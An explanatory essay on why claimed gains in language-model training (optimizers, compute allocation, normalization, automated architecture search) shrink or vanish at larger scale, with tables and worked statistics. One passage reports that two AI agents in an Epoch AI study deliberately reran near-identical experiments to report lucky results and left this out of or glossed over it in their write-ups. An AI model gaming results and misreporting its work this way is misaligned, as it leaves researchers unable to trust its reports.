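Even when the code is correct, poor tuning can distort a comparison in two ways. Hyperparameters that suit the new method better than the old one produce a false gain, and hyperparameters that suit one model size better than another produce a false trend with scale. Both errors have affected research on optimizers, on how to divide compute between parameters and data, and on where to place layer normalization.

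### What an optimizer does

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients, which show how the loss changes with each weight, into updates of the weights. The usual choice for language models has been AdamW, which treats every weight separately:

w ← w - η·m/(√v + ε) - η·λ·w

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v makes each weight move by roughly η per step, whether its gradients are large or small. The last term, weight decay, pulls each weight slightly towards zero, with a strength set by λ.

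Some newer optimizers work on whole matrices of weights. An update that follows a typical gradient matrix changes a layer's output strongly in a few directions and weakly in the others. Muon evens out these strengths by writing the averaged gradient as U·Σ·Vᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ holds the strength in each direction, and then dropping Σ. SOAP rotates the gradient to axes along which its entries are less correlated, applies an AdamW-style update there and rotates the result back.

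### Claimed and measured speed-ups

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-tested AdamW and ten alternatives, several of which were claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many of the original papers took their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A weak baseline could therefore account for most of the claimed gains.

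For a fairer comparison, they tuned each optimizer separately in models with 130 to 520 million parameters. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change met that threshold. They then fitted formulas to the best settings and used the formulas to choose hyperparameters for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The speed-up is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the number the other optimizer used.

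No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The best ones, all matrix-based, came close to that at 130 million parameters but were only about 1.3 times as fast at 300 to 520 million and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, their advantage no longer appeared on downstream tasks, where AdamW averaged 67.2 percent and Muon 67.0. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at seven billion parameters. SOAP's inventors, among the few to tune their baseline independently, had claimed a 1.4-fold speed-up, closer to the measured results than any other claim.

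The best settings also differed between optimizers. Lion, which like AdamW treats weights separately, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Any shared value would have put one of them at a disadvantage, and the fixed recipe that Zhao and colleagues defended carries this risk. Comparing optimizers before training finished could also mislead, because their loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training.

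### Carrying hyperparameters to larger models

Repeating this tuning for a very large model would take too much compute, so researchers need a rule for adapting settings from small models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a poor rule could explain why the speed-ups seem to shrink.

The best learning rate depends on the width of the model. Each output of a layer is a sum of d terms, one for each input, where d is the width. The starting weights are random, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only with √d. Training updates don't cancel, because they all push the output in the direction that lowers the loss. If AdamW moves each of the d weights by about η, the output moves by about η·d. A model four times as wide therefore needs a quarter of the learning rate to move the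 output by the same amount. Muon fixes the strength of its whole update, so its learning rate for the square matrices inside the network can stay the same at any width.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, applies this reasoning to every layer. For any width, it sets the starting weights and learning rates so that each layer's output changes as much as possible at every step without becoming unstable. A team can then tune a small model and reuse its settings, rescaled by these rules, in a much larger one.

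Qiu and colleagues worked out such rules for Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo, and added one for weight decay taken from earlier experiments. Under that rule, the pull towards zero at each step, η·λ, should be inversely proportional to width. This happens automatically with AdamW because η already shrinks as width grows, but with Muon η stays constant, so λ has to shrink instead.

Three optimizers were tuned on a 190-million-parameter model and then used to train models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When learning rate and weight decay were adjusted for model size by the correct rules, all three were about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW at every size. When both settings were held constant, the advantage quickly disappeared. Muon was also tested with a rule that suits AdamW, which sets both in inverse proportion to width. Its speed-up over AdamW at 1.4 billion parameters was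 then below 1.1, although that model was only three times as wide as the smallest.

This may explain the decline that Wen and colleagues measured. They kept λ fixed and adjusted only Muon's learning rate for larger models, because one value of λ had been nearly optimal in tests at up to 520 million parameters. At 1.2 billion, they checked their predicted hyperparameters with a full search only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were slightly off at that size, the comparison would understate its lead. The two studies also differ in data and batch size, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

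Such small errors matter because loss changes slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to about 40 percent more or less compute. By the same rule, the disagreement over whether a speed-up is 1.1 or 1.4 amounts to roughly 1 percent of the loss.

μP leaves several problems unsolved. It describes a network of unlimited width after a fixed number of steps, while real networks have limited width and larger ones train for longer. For SOAP, its predictions failed from the first steps of training. Qiu and colleagues largely fixed this by splitting each matrix into blocks of constant size, and a direct limit on the strength of the update helped other optimizers. They also cite larger experiments with Adam in which μP set the learning rate considerably too high, and advise caution when width grows more than tenfold.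 μP itself gives the wrong rule for weight decay, so they had to rely on experiments for that.

The method also needs a new derivation for each new kind of update, and may need one for a different architecture. Even a perfect rule only transfers settings from a small model to a larger one, so someone still has to find good settings for the small model first.

### Muon in larger models

Muon is unlikely to stop helping at a few billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026), from Nvidia, compared it with AdamW on two mixture-of-experts models. One had 30 billion parameters, three billion of them active, and was trained on three trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, eight billion of them active, and was trained on one trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on both.

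| Test | AdamW, 30 billion | Muon, 30 billion | AdamW, 72 billion | Muon, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.5 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 83.3 |

In the larger model, Muon's batches were twice as large as AdamW's, which lets a developer spread the work over more chips. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW got worse with larger batches while Muon and SOAP did not.

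Each run took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly eight times the compute at which Wen and colleagues expected AdamW to overtake Muon. But their prediction was for a dense model with 20 training tokens per parameter, while the Nvidia models had 125 and 1,000 tokens per active parameter. Wen and colleagues had also found that matrix-based optimizers gain more when there is more data, so their prediction could still be right for dense models trained at the lower ratio. Khona and colleagues give no speed-up figure. They transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching the average update size rather than tuning each optimizer separately, and Qiu and colleagues consider this method incorrect for Muon. If Qiu and colleagues are right, the Nvidia results may understate how well Muon can perform.

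Developers of very large models already use Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes using Muon for most of the network because it converges faster and trains more stably. DeepSeek, too, rescaled Muon's updates so that it could reuse its AdamW hyperparameters. Neither company's use of Muon shows how large the gain is.

An optimizer's lead in loss per token can also disappear when training time is compared instead. According to *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps in image-generating models from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. But each Muon step took longer, so AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which compared small models on one chip, Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time, and AdamW did better on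 language. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a good implementation kept this overhead below 10 percent.

Fine-tuning may reverse the ranking too. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

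SOAP had a different problem, which got worse with model size. To save compute, its standard implementation updates the rotation only about every ten steps and leaves out the latest gradient. Khona and colleagues found that with large batches, the rotation lagged behind the rapid changes early in training. At 621 million parameters, the loss oscillated but then recovered, so the final loss alone would not have revealed the problem. At eight billion, training diverged. Updating the rotation at every step with the current gradient removed the loss spikes, which showed that the shortcut caused them rather than SOAP itself.

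### How to divide compute between parameters and data

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that as compute (C) grows, most of it should go into larger models. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, so a developer with 1,000 times as much compute should make the model 155 times as large but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow as C^0.5, which means about 32 times as much of each for the same increase in compute. They used this rule to train Chinchilla, which beat larger models that had used similar amounts of compute. By then, developers had built several models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

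Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate schedule, because Kaplan's team had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this and other explanations in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the older result with 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one choice at a time on two datasets. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters.

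| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuned batch size, learning rate and averaging, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their compute count, which lowered the total by about 10 percent for the larger models but by about 90 percent for the smallest. Suppose the best model size and the number of tokens both grow 100-fold. Compute then grows 10,000-fold, so the true exponent relating model size to compute is 0.5. If the count excludes 90 percent of the smallest model and 10 percent of the largest, model size appears to grow 900-fold and compute 90,000-fold, giving an apparent exponent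 of log(900)/log(90,000), or about 0.6.

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. By Hoffmann's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a model with five million parameters should train on only 100 million tokens in total. The small models therefore had to train far too long to get through the warmup, which made it look as if small compute budgets needed a lot of data. The batches of half a million tokens were also too large for small models, which would have reached their ideal amount of training in a few hundred steps.

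Matching the decay to each run, the original suspect, made little difference. Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.5 without any decay.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the error to how parameters were counted alone. They used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training runs for models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, out of the count. This gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

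The two explanations differ partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88, then estimated a correction for their oversized batches and arrived at 0.73. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues also explain the 0.88. When Porian and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters but kept the old count and warmup, they got 0.72, almost exactly the published value. The advice that developers followed was therefore wrong mainly because of the count and the warmup.

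All these errors shrink as models grow. The last layer accounts for a smaller share of total compute, a fixed warmup takes up a smaller share of training, and the loss depends less on exact settings. Because the errors were large only for small models, they changed the slope of the trend. They were not visible in the curve of loss against compute because two of them nearly cancelled. Poor settings raised the small models' losses, while leaving out the last layer's compute made those models appear to use less compute than they did. In Porian's experiments, the faulty curve almost coincides with the fully corrected one.

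Finding better settings took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/2,000 of the compute used to train Chinchilla. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025) found that Hoffmann's result holds under different ways of counting parameters and even with sizeable deliberate errors in the counts. Gundlach and colleagues credit the correction with a 3.7-fold efficiency gain by 2023.

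### How much tuning small models need

Lourie and colleagues make the strongest case that small experiments can predict how larger models will perform. They argue that researchers who found no reliable scaling laws in small models had tuned too little. They drew hyperparameters at random for models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, varying batch size, learning rate, warmup and weight decay, among others. They fitted scaling laws to models of up to 34 million parameters and checked the predictions on larger ones.

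With 4 settings per model size, no law was visible, and with 16 the points were still too scattered for a usable fit. A law appeared at 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only at 256. Other choices mattered less. All six ways of counting parameters gave a reasonable law. Lourie and colleagues judged a law by how well it predicted loss, not by the division of compute it recommended, so this result need not conflict with the findings on Kaplan's error. Porian's two nearly identical curves show that a way of counting parameters can do no harm to loss predictions and still distort the recommended division of compute.

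Small models need a lot of tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A team that tries four random settings therefore has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one within that range for the smaller model and a 73 percent chance for the larger. The team will usually underestimate the small model, so the loss will seem to fall faster with scale than it does.

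Tuning to within 0.1 bits per character is also far too imprecise for comparing two good architectures. That margin amounts to a difference of roughly 0.3 in loss per token, about ten times the lead that attention residuals had in Kimi's model ladder.

Lourie and colleagues also estimated γ, the number of hyperparameters, or combinations of them, that effectively influence the loss near its best value. It fell to about one as models grew. The gap to the best possible loss after M random trials shrinks roughly as M^(-2/γ). By their calculation, a result that takes 100 trials with two effective hyperparameters takes about 14 with one and 860 with three.

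They recommend searching thoroughly at small sizes and then using simple rules to choose the settings for large models, which are less sensitive to the exact values. Muon's sensitivity to its scaling rule is a reason for caution. A large model can lose much of a 1.4-fold gain in compute even with a setting that is close to optimal in loss.

### Pre-norm and post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that had taken the field about three years to settle: whether to normalize before each part of a transformer layer (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The original transformer used post-norm.

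Baevski and Auli switched to pre-norm in 2018 because post-norm was delicate to train. A year later, Nguyen and Salazar found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation between languages with plenty of data. Most researchers accepted pre-norm only after Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that it gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep models, which were expensive to test.

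Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm and post-norm models at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 random hyperparameter settings for pre-norm at each size. Because post-norm was harder to tune, they tried about 512 settings for it at the two smaller sizes, and 128 at the largest. The whole experiment took about as much compute as a handful of training runs at one billion parameters.

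Post-norm was more sensitive than pre-norm at every size. As the models grew, pre-norm results clustered near the best loss, while many post-norm runs still ended at a clearly worse loss. Models with equal loss did about equally well on simple question-answering tasks regardless of design, so loss was a fair basis for comparison. Over the sizes tested, pre-norm's loss improved faster with scale.

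This agrees with the choice the field eventually made, but the researchers knew the answer in advance, and the test was not quite even. They tried four times as many hyperparameter settings for post-norm as for pre-norm at the small sizes, but the same number at the largest, where post-norm was still hard to tune. That may have made post-norm seem to scale worse than it does. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could improve its scaling law. They also argue that a design is worse in practice if nobody can find good hyperparameters for it, even if it is better in theory.

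Lourie and colleagues could not determine from their data which design wins at much larger scale. If both designs have the same irreducible loss, their extrapolated curves keep pre-norm ahead at every size, but if each has its own, post-norm overtakes it at a size larger than any they tested. Fits under both assumptions predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well. The answer depends on the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate precisely even from hundreds of well-tuned small runs. The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and scaled better within the measured range, and they advise against picking a design by its extrapolated loss alone.

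## Automated architecture searches run on small models

Lourie and colleagues used about 1,500 small runs to compare two designs. An automated search usually gives each design a single run, so the same number of runs covers hundreds of designs, but each result is much noisier. Researchers then have to test how much of the winner's lead is not due to noise and how much remains in a larger model.

### The Evolved Transformer and Primer

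In neural architecture search, a program proposes designs, trains them and uses their scores to decide what to try next. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) describes an early search that trained 12,800 networks on small images. It also cites a random search that beat evolutionary searches because people had chosen a good set of designs to search.

Google found the Evolved Transformer (2019) through an evolutionary search on translation. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of that search at up to $150,000. Its own method, at about $1,250 a run, found a design that did slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four tests. Google had reported that the Evolved Transformer translated better than the ordinary transformer at both small and large sizes, but in Tay and colleagues' tests on other language tasks,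 it fell behind the ordinary transformer as it grew.

Parts of the architecture from Google's next search held up better. *Primer* (2021) reported that its gains grew with compute, and that a 1.9-billion-parameter version needed a third of the compute of a comparable transformer. Most of the gain came from two changes: squaring the output of the activation function, and adding a small convolution after the queries, keys and values. The squared activation is the ReLU² that beat the baseline at both sizes in the Tencent re-test. At 1.2 billion parameters, the baseline would have needed roughly 1.3 times the compute to match it. That is a useful gain but much smaller than the threefold one Primer reported, though the re-test left out the convolution.

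### ASI-Arch

Language models have since replaced the random mutations. In July 2025, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues) introduced ASI-Arch, in which language-model agents propose a design, write its code, train it and analyse the result. The search started from DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that uses the delta rule, and tested designs in three stages.

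| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 |
| Second test | 340 million | 1 billion | about 400 |
| Final test | 340 million | 15 billion | 5 |

During the search, a design's score depended equally on its loss, its benchmark results and a rating from another language model. About three quarters of the designs beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks at 20 million parameters. The team described 106 of the designs in the second test as state of the art.

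The search's benchmark results were noisy. The team used 500 questions from each of seven benchmarks, so the choice of questions alone gives a model's average score a standard error of about 0.8 points. At this size, the typical winner led Gated DeltaNet, the stronger baseline, by only 0.7 points.

In the published scores, a design's benchmark lead at 20 million parameters predicted little about its lead at 340 million. Among 101 of the winning designs, the ten with the best scores at 20 million parameters led Gated DeltaNet by an average of 3.0 points, while the ten with the worst trailed it by 0.2. At 340 million, the two groups led by 1.35 and 1.26 points, respectively. This comparison somewhat understates how well the small tests predict performance, because it includes only designs that also did well at the larger size. Training loss was a better predictor. The ten designs with the lowest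 loss at 20 million parameters had a loss 0.051 below Gated DeltaNet's at 340 million, compared with 0.028 below for the ten with the highest.

In the final test, the five chosen designs averaged 48.2 to 48.5 percent on eight tasks, ahead of Mamba2 (47.8), Gated DeltaNet (47.3) and DeltaNet (46.5). Zhao and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.21 points between seeds in a similar test of larger models. If the noise was about the same here, the leads of 0.3 to 0.7 points over Mamba2 are between one and a little over two times the typical difference between two runs. Half of the best design's lead over DeltaNet comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Always answering yes would score about 62 percent on BoolQ, and every model scored lower than that.

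Larger size may also have helped the new designs. Most designs in the search had 400 to 600 million parameters, compared with about 340 million for DeltaNet, apparently all counted in the larger configuration. The team removed designs with excessive parameter counts before the second test, but any remaining size difference would still favour the new designs.

Liu, Nan and colleagues also announced a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of winning designs rose in a straight line with computing time. A search that never got better at finding designs would also produce a straight line. If 6 percent of its candidates always passed a fixed test, the number of passes would grow in proportion to the number of candidates. The winning designs also relied mostly on familiar parts, such as gates and convolutions. The team used a language model to trace the origin of each component,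 and it classed only 6.6 percent of the components in the winning designs as original.

The team later tested some designs at a larger size. A 2026 revision of the paper, retitled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, reports that five designs with 1.3 billion parameters scored 0.07 to 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet. The smallest of these leads is clearly within the noise. The five designs also trained more slowly and used more memory. In the original version's final test, on smaller models, the leads were 1.6 to 2.0 points, though the two comparisons may differ in more than size.

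*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports that its best linear-attention design improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as the best human design, Mamba2. Mamba2 leads DeltaNet by only 0.34 points, so the new design's gain is about one point. The ratio is unreliable because Mamba2's lead is so small. A change of 0.2 points in Mamba2's score could more than double the ratio or cut it by more than a third.

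### Why the best of many results is too good

A measured gain is the true gain plus noise. The design with the highest measured gain is usually a fairly good one that also had a lucky run, so its measured gain is larger than its true gain. This selection bias gets worse as a search gets longer.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 designs once each. The designs' true gains average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. If the gains and the noise are normally distributed, the highest measured gain is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.72 points. True differences account for only a fifth of the variance (0.01 out of 0.05), so on average a fifth of the winner's measured gain is real, or about 0.14 points.

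With only ten designs, the winner would have a measured gain of about 0.34 points and a true gain of 0.07. The longer search finds a better design, but overstates its gain by 0.58 points instead of 0.27.

If the team retests the winner in a larger model, its lead will probably drop from 0.72 points to about 0.14. Scale has no effect in this example, so the lead would drop just as much in a repeat at the original size with a new seed, but the result looks like a gain that fades with scale. A correction for multiple tests, like the one applied to the Tencent results, makes the team less likely to accept a worthless design, but doesn't correct the size of the measured gain.

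### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published an experiment called autoresearch. An agent edited the training code of nanochat, his small language model project, and trained the model for up to five minutes after each edit. If the validation loss fell, the agent kept the change and built on it. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and kept about 20.

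Karpathy then applied these changes to a 24-layer model. They cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The newsletter The AI Corner writes that all the changes carried over and that their gains added up.

The 11 percent gain is good evidence that the 20 changes together helped. It is weaker evidence about individual changes, which contributed an average of only about 0.6 percent each, so a few of them could easily have been useless. The agent's rule would accept some useless changes by chance. If none of the 700 changes had any effect, the first would still have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original run, the second would have a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier runs, and so on, which adds up to about six accepted changes. The agent kept about three times as many, so most were probably real improvements.

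The step in scale was also small. Doubling the number of layers in a nanochat model makes it roughly eight times as large, because its width grows with its depth. The larger model still trained in under two hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed only about 5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, some 20 million times less than GPT-6 Astra used.

Many of the changes were repairs or new settings rather than new architectures. One added a multiplier whose absence had left attention spread over too many tokens. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a separate 10.5-hour session in which the agent lowered the loss by 2.82 percent, with the largest single gain coming from halving the batch size. Adding the missing multiplier probably helps at any model size. A smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes, but the best batch size usually grows with the length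 of training, so halving it could harm a long run.

Fortune (2026) reports that some critics considered autoresearch little more than existing automated tuning methods. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was much less powerful. An agent that can read papers and form hypotheses may well start with better ideas, but it is just as prone to selection bias if it selects changes based on single noisy runs.

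### A winner retested at 1.3 billion parameters

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An et al., 2026) describes a smaller search with a clearer test of scale. Sixteen GPT-6 Astra agents with different scientific specialities proposed changes to Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2). They trained 63 candidates of about 150 million parameters each, using the same compute for every candidate. The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, supplements GDN2's matrix memory with a vector that supplies the same information to every query. The model updates the vector first, so the matrix only has to correct the remaining error.

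The team then trained the winner and the human-designed baselines at 1.3 billion parameters. They had already chosen the winner, so luck in the search could not inflate its score in this test. The table shows its lead over GDN2.

| Test | During the search, 150 million | Full test, 150 million | Full test, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (points) | 21.1 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Common sense (points) | 0.2 | -0.3 | 1.9 |
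| Reduction in WikiText perplexity | – | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Reduction in LAMBADA perplexity | – | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Most of the retrieval lead disappeared before the model got any larger. Instead of the full test, which makes the model generate an answer, the search used a quick substitute that checked whether the model predicted the right continuation. A 21-point lead on 768 questions is too large to be explained by which questions were chosen, so the agents had probably found a design that was particularly good at the substitute.

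The rest of the retrieval lead almost vanished at 1.3 billion parameters. By contrast, on the same tests, the lead of an older improvement, GDN2, over the original Gated DeltaNet grew from 8.9 points at the small size to 11.9 at the large one.

The gain in predicting text is more durable. The larger models used about 56 times as much compute. With the scaling exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured, a constant compute-equivalent gain would give a lead in loss about a third smaller at that scale. The WikiText lead shrank by slightly more than a third, which is consistent with a nearly constant gain, while the LAMBADA lead shrank by nearly two thirds. The common-sense lead partly reflects a weak result for GDN2, which fell from first among the three human designs to last. The new design led the best human design by only 0.6 points.

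The results also depend on what the agents optimize. In a separate search that optimized only perplexity, they found a design with much lower LAMBADA perplexity (46.4 instead of 52.3), but it did worse on retrieval, common sense and WikiText.

### Can agents invent training methods?

Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new post-training method, a harder task than improving an existing design (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol reached 35 percent of that gain by a generous count, but its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 percent after adjustment for time and for results outside the rules. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

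Both agents also exploited noise on purpose. They repeated nearly identical runs and reported the better results. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory that automates its searches therefore needs a final test that the agents can't keep retaking until they get a good score.

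Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reimplementing the method. The experiment did not test whether any of the agents' methods would help a larger model.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) contains 140 tasks in which an agent must improve one component of a machine learning system without exceeding a limit on model size, and show that the improvement holds in several settings. Agents were better at tuning than at inventing methods, and were far from reliably beating human designs. To reduce the compute needed, the researchers scaled tasks down only where known methods still ranked in their published order. This check is sensible, but a small-scale test that ranks known methods correctly can still rank a new one incorrectly.

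*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports results for 13 models on 45 research tasks with hidden tests. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, but no model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pretraining tasks. The scoring may partly explain the low pretraining results. On tasks where a perfect score means zero loss, that score is unattainable because some loss is irreducible. Lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would be a very large improvement for a new architecture, but it would close only 7 percent of the gap.

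Neither benchmark measures how an agent's gain changes across a long series of model sizes. OpenRSI has previewed a pretraining task that comes closer, with models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. A single attempt takes 18,432 H100-hours, about 26 times as many as running all 140 MLS-Bench tasks.

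## Why some gains vanish and others grow

Some of these gains were never real, some held at every size, and some failed only in larger models. The table lists the best-supported cause for each case. Sizes are parameter counts unless the table gives another unit.

| Case | Sizes tested | What happened | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most designs in the Google and Tencent re-tests | 223 million; 1.2 billion | No clear gain over an ordinary transformer | Noise, uneven tuning or dependence on one codebase |
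| ASI-Arch's designs | 20 million to 1.3 billion | Lead over DeltaNet shrank | Noise: the search selected lucky runs |
| Muon and similar optimizers | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Speed-up well below the claims, and smaller in larger models | Undertuned baseline, then probably settings that did not suit the larger size |
| Convolutional networks on images | 1.3 to 303 million images | Led with little data, trailed with plenty | Data replaced a built-in assumption, though a stronger convolutional network later caught up |
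| MiniMax's linear-attention hybrid | Not published | Matched full attention, then fell behind on multi-hop reasoning | A cost that standard benchmarks could not show |
| HybridNorm | 1.2 and 3 billion | Led, then diverged | Instability |
| Hyper-connections | 1.2 to 27 billion | Helped at every size, but the loss surged at the largest | Instability |
| Mixture-of-experts models | 15 million to 1.3 billion active | Researchers predicted a fade that later studies did not find | A misleading test with a fixed amount of text |
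| Attention residuals | 194 to 528 million active | Roughly constant gain | A saving that does not depend on scale |
| Lightweight convolution | Five sizes, tiny to XL | Almost level, then far behind | A remaining bottleneck: poor access to distant words |
| Transformer against LSTM | 1.6 to 29 million | Lead grew | A removed bottleneck: fixed-size memory |

The evidence is best where somebody changed the suspected cause and the problem went away. DeepSeek did this with hyper-connections, and Wen and colleagues did it with AdamW's learning rate. The MiniMax row rests on the company's own account, and nobody has tested the proposed explanation for HybridNorm's divergence.

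### Why most changes leave the exponent alone

Most changes to a transformer barely affect its scaling exponent, so their gains stay roughly constant as compute grows. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four later refinements at once, the exponent hardly fell. The exponent was also about the same with Adam as with an older optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum.

Before the transformer became standard, researchers at Baidu concluded that better designs lower the loss curve without making it steeper. For *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues used about 50 years of GPU time to train translation, language, image and speech models on datasets of increasing size. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, despite their very different designs, had almost the same exponent relating loss to dataset size, about 0.066. Two speech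 recognizers with different decoders shared an exponent of about 0.30. Adam lowered the loss of a character-level language model by about 5 percent compared with SGD, but the exponents were nearly equal, at 0.095 and 0.094. The team inferred that researchers should be able to explore architectures on small datasets.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose that predicting text takes many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(-(1+α)). If a model learns the most common skills first, the reducible loss after n skills is proportional to n^(-α). If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters learns N/c of them, so

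L - E ∝ (N/c)^(-α)

An architecture that fits each skill into half as many parameters halves c. This has the same effect as doubling N at every model size, so the gain is scale-invariant. The exponent α depends only on how common the skills are in the text, so a new architecture can't change it.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, reach a similar conclusion from geometry. They treat the data as points on a surface with d dimensions, one for each independent way the examples vary. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes 2^d times as many points. If the model interpolates linearly between them, its error falls with the square of the distance and its loss with the fourth power. The exponent is therefore about 4/d, or 0.1 for data with 40 dimensions.

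### How far the data determine the exponent

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) tested the geometric theory on artificial data whose dimension they could choose, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was less clear on real images. Adding random noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, while merging 100 image categories into fewer, broader ones did not. This suggests the exponent depends more on the structure of the inputs than on the task.

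A more demanding test is to predict the exponent before training a series of models. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the chance patterns in a text of P tokens, which have a strength of about 1/√P. A model can learn from a link between two tokens only if the link is stronger than these chance patterns. Links weaken with distance n as n^(-β), so the useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)). Uncertainty about the next token falls with context length n as n^(-γ), so the reducible loss falls as P^(-γ/(2β)).

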